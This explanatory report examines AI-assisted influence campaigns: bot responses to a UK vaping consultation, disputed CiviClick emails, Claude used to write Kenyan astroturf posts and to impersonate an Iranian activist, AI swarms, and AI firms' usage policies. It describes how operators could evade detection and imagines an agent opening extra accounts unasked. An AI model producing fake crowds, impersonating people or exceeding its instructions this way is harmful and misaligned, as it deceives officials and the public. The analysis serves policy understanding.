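The British consultation on smoking and youth vaping ran for eight weeks in late 2023 and drew 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care concluded that bots had sent 90,835 of them and discarded those. In October 2026, Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a study of the discarded responses in the journal *Tobacco Control*, using material they obtained through a freedom of information request.

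Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that every bot response consisted of ticked boxes with no written text. All but two of these responses answered only three questions, and more than 99.9% opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Among the 27,921 responses it accepted, 79.6% were in favour, and the ban went ahead.

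The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls this the first peer-reviewed evidence of large-scale automated interference in such a consultation. The study does not identify the technology used, so it is not evidence about AI agents. The Guardian described the senders as AI bots, but a simple script can also tick three boxes 90,000 times. Maani and Gilmore could not establish who was responsible, and they had to rely on the department's own classification because the department refused to release the technical data behind it.

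The department caught the bots because they were carelessly run. It said that their answers did not fit the path a person takes through the form, and that many were duplicates sent rapidly from a few internet addresses. An agent with a browser would go through the form page by page, as a person does. Its operator could spread the responses over eight weeks and many addresses, and have it write a different paragraph in each text box. A department spokesperson said the controls had worked effectively, which is true of this attempt, but as Maani told the Guardian, nobody knows about the campaigns that go undetected.

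The number of messages officials received was a poor guide to public opinion long before AI agents began sending them. In an earlier British consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, organized campaigns accounted for 665,989 of 668,433 responses, though officials could at least see that those responses came from campaigns.

In 2026, Philip Morris put up posters in tobacco shops with codes that customers could scan to reach a site with an AI tool, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*. The tool helped people answer a European Commission consultation on tobacco. Eunews (2026) reports that the site offered dozens of talking points, most of them against stricter rules. Two Dutch news organizations calculated that about 30% of all responses came through the tool, according to Torbidoni (2026) in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’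 the EU tobacco consultation*. DutchNews calls hundreds of the responses fake, while the company says it was helping people take part. Even if a real smoker submitted every response, scanning a code in a shop takes so little effort that it is weak evidence of strong feeling.

### Whom each response would exclude

Public bodies have several ways to deal with such messages. All of them leave somebody out, though not the same people.

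The easiest response is to ignore volume. The office of Graeme Downie, a Labour MP, has stopped answering automated "click to write to your MP" campaigns so that its exhausted staff can deal with individual letters, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. Little is lost if an office reads a template once and notes how many people sent it. Cabaldon's bill, introduced in February 2026, goes further and would let California's public agencies disregard comments generated by AI. That could silence the man from the earlier example who controls his computer with his eyes, along with immigrants who use a chatbot to correct their English. A professional campaigner can tell an agent to avoid bullet points so that its comments look less like AI writing.

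Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees freedom of information, has taken a more sensible approach. Its May 2026 guidance treats AI-drafted requests like any others, but allows authorities to refuse some repeated, near-identical requests and organized campaigns. Officials can check for repetition much more reliably than for AI authorship. The council could still refuse requests from the tenant's neighbours if they all asked for the same rent figures.

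Limits on length deal with 200-page complaints but not with 4,200 short letters. Some British ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about public services, have introduced such limits, and TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that bodies are also considering template forms in place of open text boxes. These measures are most likely to hurt people whose problems really are complicated.

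A fee would reduce the number of messages, and Australia has considered bringing back charges for freedom of information requests. But a fee would make sending a message depend on willingness to spend money rather than time, so ten dollars would deter a poor tenant who cares a great deal sooner than a rich landlord who cares a little. Requiring people to appear in person keeps agents out entirely, but it also excludes carers, night-shift workers and many disabled people. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such obstacles are hardest on people who are poor, less used to computers or otherwise vulnerable.

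Verifying identity would probably have stopped the vaping bots, because each of the 90,835 responses would have needed a different person. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for the most exposed services, partly because it lets a government limit how often each person can submit. But digital identity excludes people without the right documents or a suitable phone, and it deters anyone afraid to be named, such as a tenant whose landlord could look up the comments. Hickler prefers asking only for a postcode, which is a lower barrier, but an agent can enter a false postcode as easily as a real one.

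Proof-of-personhood credentials are meant to avoid the loss of privacy. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out the idea in a 2024 paper, *Personhood Credentials*. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person and gives each person only one credential. The holder's phone can then prove to a council's website that it has a valid credential without revealing whose it is. The website receives a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit, so it can refuse a second response. Other websites receive different pseudonyms, so they cannot combine their records.

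These credentials still exclude anyone the issuer cannot or will not verify, and people who distrust the issuer, who may include many of those with a grievance against the government. The council would also need separate proof that the holder lives in the city. And people can sell the use of a credential or hand it to an agent. In the invented city, all 4,200 letters come from real residents, who would each pass an identity check or a personhood check. Either check would let the council count the people behind the letters, but the council still wouldn't know how much effort they had made or who cares strongly.

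If the council surveyed 500 residents chosen at random, and they answered, it could estimate the share who care strongly to within about three percentage points. It could then tell 10% from 20%, which it could not do from the letters once agents were writing them. Unsolicited messages would not change the result, however many were sent. Survey respondents can also say "I care strongly" without any effort, but they have less reason to exaggerate if they did not set out to influence the decision.

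Sampling excludes nearly everyone, including people who know something the council does not. If 300 tenants in the city face eviction, a sample of 500 will include about 15 of them, and a citizens' assembly of 30 residents will include about one. People the council picks can also decline, and those with young children or irregular shifts are probably more likely to. Samples work well for broad questions about what residents want, but they are much worse for finding specific problems, such as a building with no working fire escape.

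Officials can learn from mass letters only if a person or a tool reads them. In a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments had introduced AI tools in response to being flooded with submissions, for example to analyse the sentiment of large numbers of planning comments. A tool that groups letters by argument can combine 3,000 differently worded versions of one complaint, which a search for duplicates would miss. When officials use such a tool, it matters less how many letters a campaign sends and more whether any of them makes a new point.

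Software may file an unusual letter under a common heading, so that no official ever sees it. In the vaping consultation, the department used software to group similar written comments from individuals, and officials then reviewed the groups with a sample of quotations. For organizations' comments, it sorted the themes by hand. This division is understandable, since the UK government counted 27,025 individuals and only 896 organizations, but it gave a trade association a better chance of a human reader than a parent with an unusual and important observation. Officials could reduce the problem by reading a random selection of the letters in full, including some that the software classed as routine.

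Officials could also talk to some of the letter writers. Bowles, in *When AI writes the complaint*, tells fellow lawyers that when a client receives a confusing AI-drafted request, it is often simplest to speak to the person who sent it. Doing the same could recover some of the lost signal. If the council phoned 30 randomly chosen letter writers and asked how the rent rule would affect them, about 21 would turn out to care strongly in the city without agents and about four in the city with them. Thirty conversations would be enough to tell the two situations apart if people answered. People who cannot use a phone would need another way to reply, and many others may not respond. When a Southern California air quality agency contacted about 175 people whose names were on suspicious emails, five replied.

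## How delegated mobilization differs from astroturfing

If a council phones the people named on letters it has received, some may say they never wrote. This is worse than learning that an agent wrote the letters, because a letter an agent writes for a resident can still express her view, while one sent in her name without her knowledge misinforms the council about what she thinks.

People often call this kind of deception astroturfing, after a brand of artificial grass. The tenant in the earlier example does not want to deceive anyone, but her agent has the tools to do so.

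### Two definitions

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) follows a 2018 paper by Kovic and colleagues in describing astroturfing as masking an orchestrated campaign as a grassroots one. This definition is based on the impression a campaign creates, so fake accounts are not essential. A company that pays real people to fill a hearing room is astroturfing if it hides the payment and they pose as concerned neighbours.

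Social media platforms look at how accounts behave. In 2018 Nathaniel Gleicher of Facebook, now Meta, defined coordinated inauthentic behaviour as groups of pages or people working together to "mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". Kunst and colleagues cite later research showing that Meta has narrowed the term from people and organizations in general to "adversarial threat actors".

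The two definitions overlap when one operator runs a hundred accounts that pose as ordinary citizens, but each covers cases the other leaves out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that ran about 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms. The sites misled readers about who ran them, so they fit the platforms' definition, but a newsroom does not claim to be a grassroots movement. A gas company that recruits real customers to post under their own names and conceals its role is astroturfing. Gleicher's wording might cover this case, because the customers mislead others about what they are doing, but Meta's narrower version probably would not.

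Neither definition mentions AI, and people can astroturf with postcards.

### Five questions

When a councillor reads a letter signed by a resident, she assumes several things that the letter doesn't state. She assumes that the resident exists, that the resident chose to send this letter, and that other letters come from other people. She also assumes that nobody with a stake in the outcome arranged it behind the scenes. If she writes back with a question, she expects the resident to answer it. Astroturfing and inauthentic behaviour make at least one of these assumptions false, so each assumption yields a question about a campaign:

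1. Is there a real person behind each voice?
2. Did that person authorize this message?
3. Is each person counted once?
4. Is the organizer or funder visible?
5. Is automation disclosed where it matters?

A real person may comment without giving their name. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on AI and public comment, quotes the campaign group Oakland Privacy, which points out that the state's open-meetings law lets people comment under an alias. A tenant who fears her landlord may need one. But if she uses three aliases to look like three tenants, she fails the third question. She may still write a letter, speak at the hearing and share a post, as long as these don't appear to come from three different people.

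The fourth question concerns whoever runs or pays for the campaign, so participants can stay private even though the organizer is disclosed. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the oil company gave that sum to a group fighting a rule on heat pumps. The money doesn't make the group's arguments wrong or its supporters fake, but a regulator who knows about it can ask how much of the opposition would exist without it. A campaign doesn't need to disclose small contributions, such as a neighbour paying for photocopies. A reasonable test is whether knowing about the support would change how recipients read the message.

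A similar test works for automation. Few people care whether software corrected a letter's spelling or inserted their name into a template. Someone who writes back about her own rent arrears would want to know that software will process her answer, and might answer differently if she knew.

The five questions don't cover whether a message is true. A campaign can pass all five and still spread a false claim about evictions, so it also has to be honest.

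### Messages the principal never read

The second question is difficult when an agent works under a standing instruction, because the person who gave the instruction may never see what the agent sends. Agency law has long dealt with a similar problem in business by setting out when the acts of one person, the agent, bind another, the principal. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. This authority can be general, so if a shop owner tells her manager to deal with the suppliers, the manager's letters bind her even if she never reads them.

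The law usually treats a program as a tool, not as an agent in this sense, so these rules apply directly to a consultant or an advocacy firm and only by analogy to the tenant's software. They are still a good guide to what her instruction covers. If she tells the software to invite the neighbours and answer their questions about the hearing, she has authorized an email with the room number. Authority includes the ordinary steps of a task, so she has also authorized a reminder the day before, but not an offer to pay for taxis.

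The neighbours might hold her to the promise of taxis anyway. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal who leads others to believe that an agent speaks for her may have to honour what it says, even when it goes beyond her instructions.

A standing instruction can cover a message its principal never read, but a message can bind her without expressing what she thinks. A contract binds people who didn't read it because the other side needs to rely on their signatures. A council uses a resident's letter as evidence of what she has experienced and what she wants. Suppose a tenant tells her agent to support a rent rule, and it writes that she lies awake worrying about eviction. The instruction covered supporting the rule, but if she sleeps well, the council has received false testimony. A standing instruction can cover arrangements and positions she has actually taken, but not facts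 about her life that she never gave the agent.

A principal can also approve an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The law then generally treats the act as authorized from the start. The principal has to know the important facts and cannot accept only the convenient half of a message. Silence can count as approval if a person who disagreed would have objected. The tenant has arguably adopted a message if she reads it in her agent's sent mail that evening and lets it stand, but not if she never opens the folder.

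Courts limit ratification when it would be unfair to others, for example because circumstances have changed. The same limit makes sense for public comments. A woman who discovers months later that somebody sent a regulator a letter in her name may decide that she agrees with it. She then has less to complain about, but the regulator has already voted believing that she chose to write.

### Fifty posts and a cloned account

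The simplest case in Anthropic's report comes from Kenya. One person used Claude to turn talking points into batches of 50 posts and told it to make them look like spontaneous grassroots commentary. Many of the posts praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved and could not identify the organization responsible.

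Fake accounts spread the posts, so most of the apparent speakers were not real citizens who could have authorized anything. Some posts may have come from real people, since Anthropic also mentions local influencers and says that Kenyan agencies commonly pay them. An influencer who takes money to praise a minister is real, has agreed to the post and is only one person. If she hides the payment, she fails only the fourth question, but she is still astroturfing.

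In this case, Claude only wrote the posts. The operator had already decided on the messages and, in several sessions, had the finished posts delivered with a button for copying them all. This is drafting, which counts as advice on the scale of delegation. A company that restricted its model's actions but not its drafts would have missed one of the clearest recorded examples of astroturfing.

In another operation, an agent did talk to people. Anthropic links the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators used a shared AI agent to process about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, including people inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware that AI was involved.

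This part of the operation was impersonation, not astroturfing, because nobody invented a crowd. The activist was a real person, which would satisfy a careless reading of the first question. The deception shows up at the second, because Anthropic does not describe him giving permission. Even if he had, his contacts would have believed they were confiding in someone they knew, and the operators used archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. His consent could not replace theirs. An Iranian opposition group has good reason to hide its members' names from the government, but that does not justify deceiving the people it talks to.

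### The emails to the air board

In June 2025, the board of Southern California's South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 against rules that would have encouraged a switch from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote (*Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*). But nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, according to the campaign's organizer, so the emails may not have decided it.

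They came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign.

When the agency checked names on the emails, only five people replied. *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, by Takemura, reports that two had sent their letters and three knew nothing about them. Mary Nichols, a former head of California's state air regulator, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that a majority of respondents had not submitted the comments in their names, which is accurate but refers to only three people. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of unauthorized letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample may not have been random, since people who never sent a letter might be more likely to reply because they were puzzled, or less likely because they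 took the enquiry for a scam.

Staff noticed other oddities. Several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address, though a platform might send all its users' letters that way. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had drafted.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says that AI did not write the letters in this campaign, although clients use the company's AI tools in others. He suggested that the three people might have forgotten, since nearly a year had passed. He had earlier said that the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates, which would mean that about 4% of them wrote. Both claims are plausible. But when two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline, the supposed senders did not know what they were talking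 about. Forgetfulness is a weaker explanation in that case, because these people had received a direct reply to an email sent in their name.

Clevinger could largely settle the matter by showing what text each person saw and when they approved it. He told the *Times* that confidentiality agreements kept him from explaining how the company generated the comments or found the people. His position had not changed by late August 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). Klink did not answer questions about who paid. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules, but that does not show that the utility funded the emails.

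Environmental groups asked the state attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate (California Environmental Voters, *Advocates call on CA attorney general, LA district attorney to investigate*). Takemura reports that no formal investigation had begun by mid-March 2026. Nichols was still calling for one in April. The agency considers its own check inconclusive.

Who approved the emails matters more than whether AI wrote them, though much of the public argument has been about AI's role. If the three people are right that they never approved the emails, somebody forged them, and could have done so just as well with a template as with a language model. If they did approve the emails and forgot, the emails were still theirs, even if AI helped write them.

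California's new law, which the legislature took up after the *Times* report, nevertheless depends on whether AI was used. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a person engaged with a government agency. If CiviClick is right that no AI wrote these letters, the ban might not have covered them even if every signature was false, though older fraud laws might have. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed the bill, argued that fraudulent bulk email existed before AI and that agencies already had tools to deal with it. The law does respect authorization by letting people use agents for their own dealings with government, provided the volume is reasonably close to what a person would ordinarily send.

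### Real supporters, machine-written posts

Kunst and colleagues describe a kind of campaign in which every participant is real and willing. They imagine a campaigning app that notifies 5,000 supporters that their side is losing the argument over a tax bill. With two taps, each supporter receives a caption AI has written for her and posts it on her own account. Within minutes the subject is trending. They call this kind of campaign "cyborg propaganda" because real people post text written by AI.

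The process begins when an organizer gives one instruction, such as "oppose the bill." A language model combines it with each supporter's background and posting history to write thousands of versions, from academic-sounding arguments to casual complaints. Software then tracks the reactions and uses the most successful posts to shape the next round.

Kunst and colleagues based this description on several products and relied partly on vendors' advertising, but much of what they describe exists. Until 2022, an app called Act.IL organized civilians to amplify political messages. A newer platform, LogiVote, writes unique comments for users to post on their own accounts and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

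In delegated mobilization, the supporters are real people who approve their posts by publishing them, and each needs only one account. The campaign hides its organizer and its use of automation. Hiding these meets researchers' definition of astroturfing, though Kunst and colleagues put cyborg propaganda in a separate category because older astroturfing could not reach this scale without obvious repetition. Cyborg propaganda probably falls outside Meta's narrowed definition, which Kunst and colleagues argue it is designed to exploit.

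Two taps are a weak endorsement, but so is signing an online petition, and few people object to petitions. A petition shows one text above all the names, so nobody mistakes 5,000 signatures for 5,000 separately reasoned opinions. The app rewrites the text for each person, which removes the evidence that they acted together. Campaigns have long asked supporters to put talking points into their own words, which also hides some coordination, but those supporters had to make the effort to write their own messages.

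Kunst and colleagues consider the defence that such tools "unionize" influence, letting ordinary people combine against elites who already benefit from algorithms. Supporters who write badly would gain the most. This is a good argument for helping people write and act together, but not for hiding that they do so, and unions usually bargain in their own name. If each post named the app, or the organizer published the instruction, supporters would keep the help and readers would know about the coordination.

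### The tenant's agent and her neighbours' names

The tenant's invitations raise few problems under the five questions. She is a real person, she signs them, and the council does not count invitations. If a tenants' union pays for the agent, the invitation should say so. When a neighbour replies, the agent should identify itself as an agent, because otherwise it would be passing as someone the neighbour may know.

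| Case | Real person? | Authorized? | Counted once? | Organizer or funder visible? | Automation disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts | Mostly not | Not for fake accounts | No | No | No |
| Imitated activist | Yes, but he was not the one talking | No sign of it | Nobody was counting | No | No |
| CiviClick emails | Apparently | Disputed | Unclear | Consultant, but not funder | Company denies AI wrote them |
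| Cyborg propaganda | Yes | Yes, by posting | Yes | No | No |
| Tenant's invitations | Yes | Yes, within her instruction | Yes | Yes | Needed once neighbours reply |

A resident who has an agent publicize a hearing could easily slip into astroturfing when the agent amplifies the notice. The agent may share the notice from her own account, but if it opens four more accounts to like and repost it, she appears to be five residents. An agent told to get the notice seen by as many people as possible might open those accounts without being asked, so her instructions should list the accounts it may use.

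Letters in her neighbours' names need the most care. Suppose 40 of them answer the invitation with "I can't come, but put my name down." They have authorized a statement that they support the rent rule, but not 40 letters in which the agent invents personal details such as a leaking roof or a sick child. To give the council real testimony, the agent could ask each neighbour how the rule would affect them, draft a letter from the answer and let them send it.

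Neighbours with no time to write their own letters could sign a joint one. Each signature would count once, and readers could see that somebody had organized the letter. If the agent instead reworded the letter 40 times to make the copies look independent, the tenant would be running cyborg propaganda in her own building, even if all 40 neighbours were willing.

### What agents add to amplification

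Fake accounts have traditionally needed either people to run them or scripts that repeat themselves. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that groups of AI agents will remove both limits. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Detection usually relies on finding accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Agents with different slang, opinions on football and hours of activity would be harder to link, and they could stay in a community for a long time and gradually shift its conversation.

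Schroeder and colleagues are most directly concerned about the harm of false consensus. People adjust their opinions partly based on what their peers seem to think. Widespread agreement is good evidence only when people reached it independently, so a thousand accounts run by one operator count as only one opinion.

A simulation suggests that agents need little direction to act as a group. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built a social network of 50 agents. They told ten of them to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users were sympathetic to the campaign and half were opposed. In each of 50 rounds, the agents could post, comment, share or follow.

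The experiment had three versions. In the first, the ten operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met privately every five rounds to review their results, and each proposed three tactics. A separate agent then compiled a ranked list of five from these proposals. As the arrangement became more structured, the operators interacted more densely with one another, their posts became more alike, and they shared the same content more often. Telling them only who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as the meetings did.

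The experiment shows that agents can find such tactics without a script, but it is weak evidence of how people would respond. Language models also played the ordinary users, so a simulated voter adopting the hashtag is not evidence that a real voter would. A fifth of the network worked for the campaign, which would be a very large share on a real platform. The researchers ran each version only three times. People also set the agents' goal and, in two versions, told them who their teammates were.

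Honest campaigns could produce the same behaviour. If the 40 neighbours each had a personal agent with a standing instruction to support the tenants' group, and the agents could identify one another, the agents might begin sharing one another's posts at the same moment without any neighbour deciding on it. Each neighbour would have authorized support in general, and there might be no organizer to disclose. A detector that looks for synchronized accounts could reasonably flag them. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots activity also comes in bursts, and that personal AI used with clear disclosure and without impersonation might help people who lack time or fluency take part. The neighbours could reduce the confusion by having their agents label automatic shares.

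If the landlords' association ran a swarm, the tenant might be tempted to respond with one too. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could win that contest. Social media often rewards outrage, and a campaign that refuses to deceive or impersonate gives up the methods that make malicious swarms effective.

### Operations with few real readers

Large numbers of fake accounts have not reliably produced large audiences. Schroeder and colleagues cite Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the cost and slow pace of human work, limits that AI could overcome. Their forecast depends on whether producing posts was the main obstacle. If the main obstacle was getting strangers to pay attention, more posts will help much less.

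Anthropic's evidence mostly favours the second explanation. Its September 2026 report covers nine influence operations, and most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, supported by more than 250 fake commenting accounts, but few real readers reacted. Anthropic rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to six. The Kenyan posts scored one. The highest score among the eight operations it rated was four, and only one operation reached it, by broadcasting daily on an established radio station. The widest authentic reach came from state media that already had audiences.

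These results may understate the danger. Anthropic often sees operations during preparation, and it stopped several before they could build a following. It also cannot track content once somebody publishes it elsewhere, and nobody can measure the reach of undetected operations.

Engagement is also the wrong measure when the target is an official count. The 20,000 emails to the air board were intended only for a handful of officials, so they did not have to spread more widely. The bots in the vaping consultation described earlier could add to the count even if nobody read their responses.

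## What AI companies allow and how their models behave

People who invent a crowd of supporters or flood a consultation often use a commercial AI model, so the company that sells it may be able to stop them. Each company bans some uses of its products in a published usage policy and trains its models to decline some requests. In politics, OpenAI mainly restricts election messages produced at scale, even honest ones, while Anthropic mainly restricts deception.

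### OpenAI's limit on campaign messages

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and efforts to discourage participation. On its own, this policy would stop a candidate's staff from using ChatGPT for almost anything. However, Bernard (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that the company's election statement was narrower than its formal policy.

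OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning more narrowly, as creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that argues, directly or by implication, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use OpenAI's products for internal memos, event logistics, research summaries and data analysis, and to draft a speech or script that a person will deliver. They may not use the products to produce campaign emails, texts or posts at scale, decide which voter gets which message, connect messages to a distribution tool, or run a chatbot that talks to voters or supporters. OpenAI prohibits messages tailored to individuals or groups even if a person reviews them before they go out. These rules apply to every user, not only official campaigns.

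Suppose a city council candidate wants to give the four tasks of mobilization to one of OpenAI's dots. The dot may help with logistics, such as comparing halls, but it may not do mass outreach or amplification. Volunteer coordination is partly allowed. The dot can probably draw up the shift rota as an internal document, but it may not answer volunteers' questions on its own, because it would then be an automated system that interacts with supporters. A person would have to send the rota and deal with the replies.

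OpenAI's rule does not follow the distinction between advice and delegated action. It forbids an agent from writing 300 tailored election appeals, even if the agent only leaves them in a drafts folder. A phone script is acceptable even if 100 volunteers read it to 30,000 people, because people deliver it and any of them can refuse to read a misleading line. The rule also favours campaigns with many volunteers over those with few.

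In 2024, OpenAI justified the ban by saying it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion. It now says the limits give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI, a reason with no obvious end date. Enforcement was weak at first. After the 2024 explanation, researchers at the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to write personalized campaign ads for different kinds of voters in about five minutes. OpenAI says its detection and enforcement have improved since then.

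### Anthropic's move from banning advocacy to banning deception

Anthropic was once stricter than OpenAI is now. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited promoting any candidate, party, issue or position, as well as lobbying officials. Under that policy, the tenant would not have been allowed to use Claude to write even one letter to the council supporting the rent rule.

The company dropped this blanket ban in September 2025. Users had complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025). The new rules prohibited political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters. Another revision, in force since November 12, 2026, removed the general ban on personalized targeting. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*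 reports that this allows, for example, preparing voter information in different languages, but that deceptive targeting and misuse of personal data remain prohibited.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now contains no general ban on campaigning or lobbying. It prohibits using fake accounts or personas to mislead people about who is speaking or how many people hold a view. Users may not intentionally hide who sponsors a message meant to influence the public or officials. They also may not send voters or officials automated messages at scale that conceal their artificial origin. A consumer-facing agent that communicates with outsiders must disclose that it is an AI by the start of the conversation. Users are responsible for what their agents do through browsers and connected accounts. If the tenant's agent opened four extra accounts to like her post, she would have broken the policy even though she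 never asked for them.

Anthropic bans fake accounts, and it also forbids spreading content through "ostensibly independent" accounts to hide that it comes from a common source. The imagined campaigning app would break only the second rule, because it spreads cyborg propaganda this way through the accounts of real supporters.

The two companies differ most over the texting agents that campaigns used in 2026. OpenAI forbids them, while Anthropic's rules seem to allow a campaign to build one on Claude if the agent discloses at the start that it is an AI. The Convos demonstration bot described earlier would probably fail that condition, because it called itself a digital assistant only when asked. Convos's scoring of voters from 0 to 100 is harder to judge. Anthropic prohibits rating people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent, but the scores measure support for a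 candidate, which is arguably neither. OpenAI's broader ban on profiling people and inferring sensitive attributes would probably rule out the scores.

Anthropic has also relaxed its rules on publishing. Its previous policy listed automatically generating and publishing media content as a high-risk use, so a professional had to review certain kinds of output. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* notes that the new version's 11 high-risk areas do not include publishing.

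Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (March 2026) gives examples of what agents may not do, including spamming government services, manipulating online polls and producing artificial likes or comments. An agent that answered the vaping consultation 90,000 times would clearly be spamming a government service. An agent that sent a council 200 letters, each from a different resident who had approved it, probably would not be, but Anthropic doesn't define spam or say how many submissions would count as spam.

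### A hearing, a march and ten friends

The table applies both companies' current rules to five requests in which a user asks an agent to write and send messages.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Invite 300 neighbours to a council hearing on a rent rule | Not campaigning, but could count as lobbying | Allowed if honest |
| Ask the same 300 people to vote for the rent rule in a referendum | Prohibited | Allowed if honest about its content, sponsor and automation |
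| Invite 5,000 people to a march against a war | Not campaigning; may be lobbying if it makes demands of officials | Allowed if honest and lawful |
| Text ten friends, each in different words, to support a school board candidate | Unclear | Allowed if honest |
| Send the council 40 letters from invented residents | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The hearing is hard to classify under OpenAI's rules because the company defines campaigning in detail but not lobbying. Organizing constituents to press a council for a new rule is lobbying in the ordinary sense of the word. If OpenAI uses the word that way, its policy prohibits the tenant's invitations and, read literally, even prohibits her from using ChatGPT to write to her own councillor. OpenAI probably does not intend this, since it says it supports responsible civic work, but the tenant cannot be sure.

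If the council put the rent rule on the ballot, that would settle the question against her, because her next 300 emails would be campaign messages, even though the sender, recipients and cause would be the same. Anthropic's requirements for her would change much less. She would still have to be honest, and she would need to take more care not to hide the automation, since the policy specifically mentions messages to voters. A line such as "my AI assistant is sending this for me" would be enough.

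The march isn't about a candidate, party or ballot measure, so OpenAI's definition of campaigning doesn't cover it, however many people the agent invites. The definition would cover it if the agent invited people to march against the governing party. Anthropic's rules might restrict the agent because of what the marchers plan to do, whatever the march is about. They forbid facilitating "the disruption of electoral or civic processes", which clearly includes blocking a vote count but less clearly includes chanting until a council adjourns. A separate ban on illegal activity would probably prohibit the agent from booking the coach to the sit-in described earlier, if the organizer revealed the plan.

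OpenAI gives no number for what counts as "scaled" outreach, so it is unclear whether a person may use its products to text ten friends about a campaign. Its ban on individualized campaign messages could cover those texts if read literally. But OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) allows campaigns to use its products for "everyday writing", and texting ten friends is hardly scaled outreach. Users would have less to guess if OpenAI set even a rough threshold, such as 50 recipients.

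OpenAI's campaign rule depends first on the subject of a message and then on scale and automation. Anthropic's rules depend mainly on deception. Neither company prohibits delegating action to an AI in itself. OpenAI's approach is easier to enforce because the company can see that an account has produced 300 versions of an election appeal, whereas Anthropic usually cannot see whether 40 neighbours agreed to the letters Claude wrote for them.

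Anthropic's approach interferes less with honest politics, but it doesn't address the problem that officials learn less from letters when writing them takes no effort. A rule against deception would have allowed all 4,200 letters in the invented city, since real residents sent them. OpenAI's rule might have stopped some, but only if the company treated letters to a council as lobbying.

### Google, Meta and others

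Bernard's survey, published in June 2026, found much less detail at other companies. Google's election page mentioned rules against deceptive advertising and manipulated media but did not discuss specific safeguards for its Gemini models. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, prohibits use for political campaigns. Microsoft did not appear to have updated its commitments from the previous election cycle, and Elon Musk's xAI had no clear election policy.

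Meta's election statement gave no information about safeguards for its AI products, though the terms for its Llama models prohibit creating or promoting disinformation. The survey appeared three months before Meta released Muse, so Meta now has more reason than most companies to say what its agent may do for a campaign.

These differences limit what any one company's rules can prevent. A campaign that OpenAI turns away can switch to a competitor, or run a downloadable model on its own computers, where the developer cannot monitor how it is used. OpenAI can also exempt chosen partners from some of its rules, which adds to the worry that AI companies will become gatekeepers of politics.

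### When the agent must ask first

Usage policies limit what people may use an agent for. Separate product rules, such as those for Muse and Duet described earlier, determine when the agent must stop and ask its user.

A user's approval does not make a prohibited message acceptable. If a dot showed the tenant 300 tailored appeals for the referendum and she approved each one, she would have given all the consent the product requires but still have broken OpenAI's campaign rule. An agent may also need her approval to send a message that the usage policy allows. Confirmation mainly protects her from unwanted actions in her name, and recipients need other protection.

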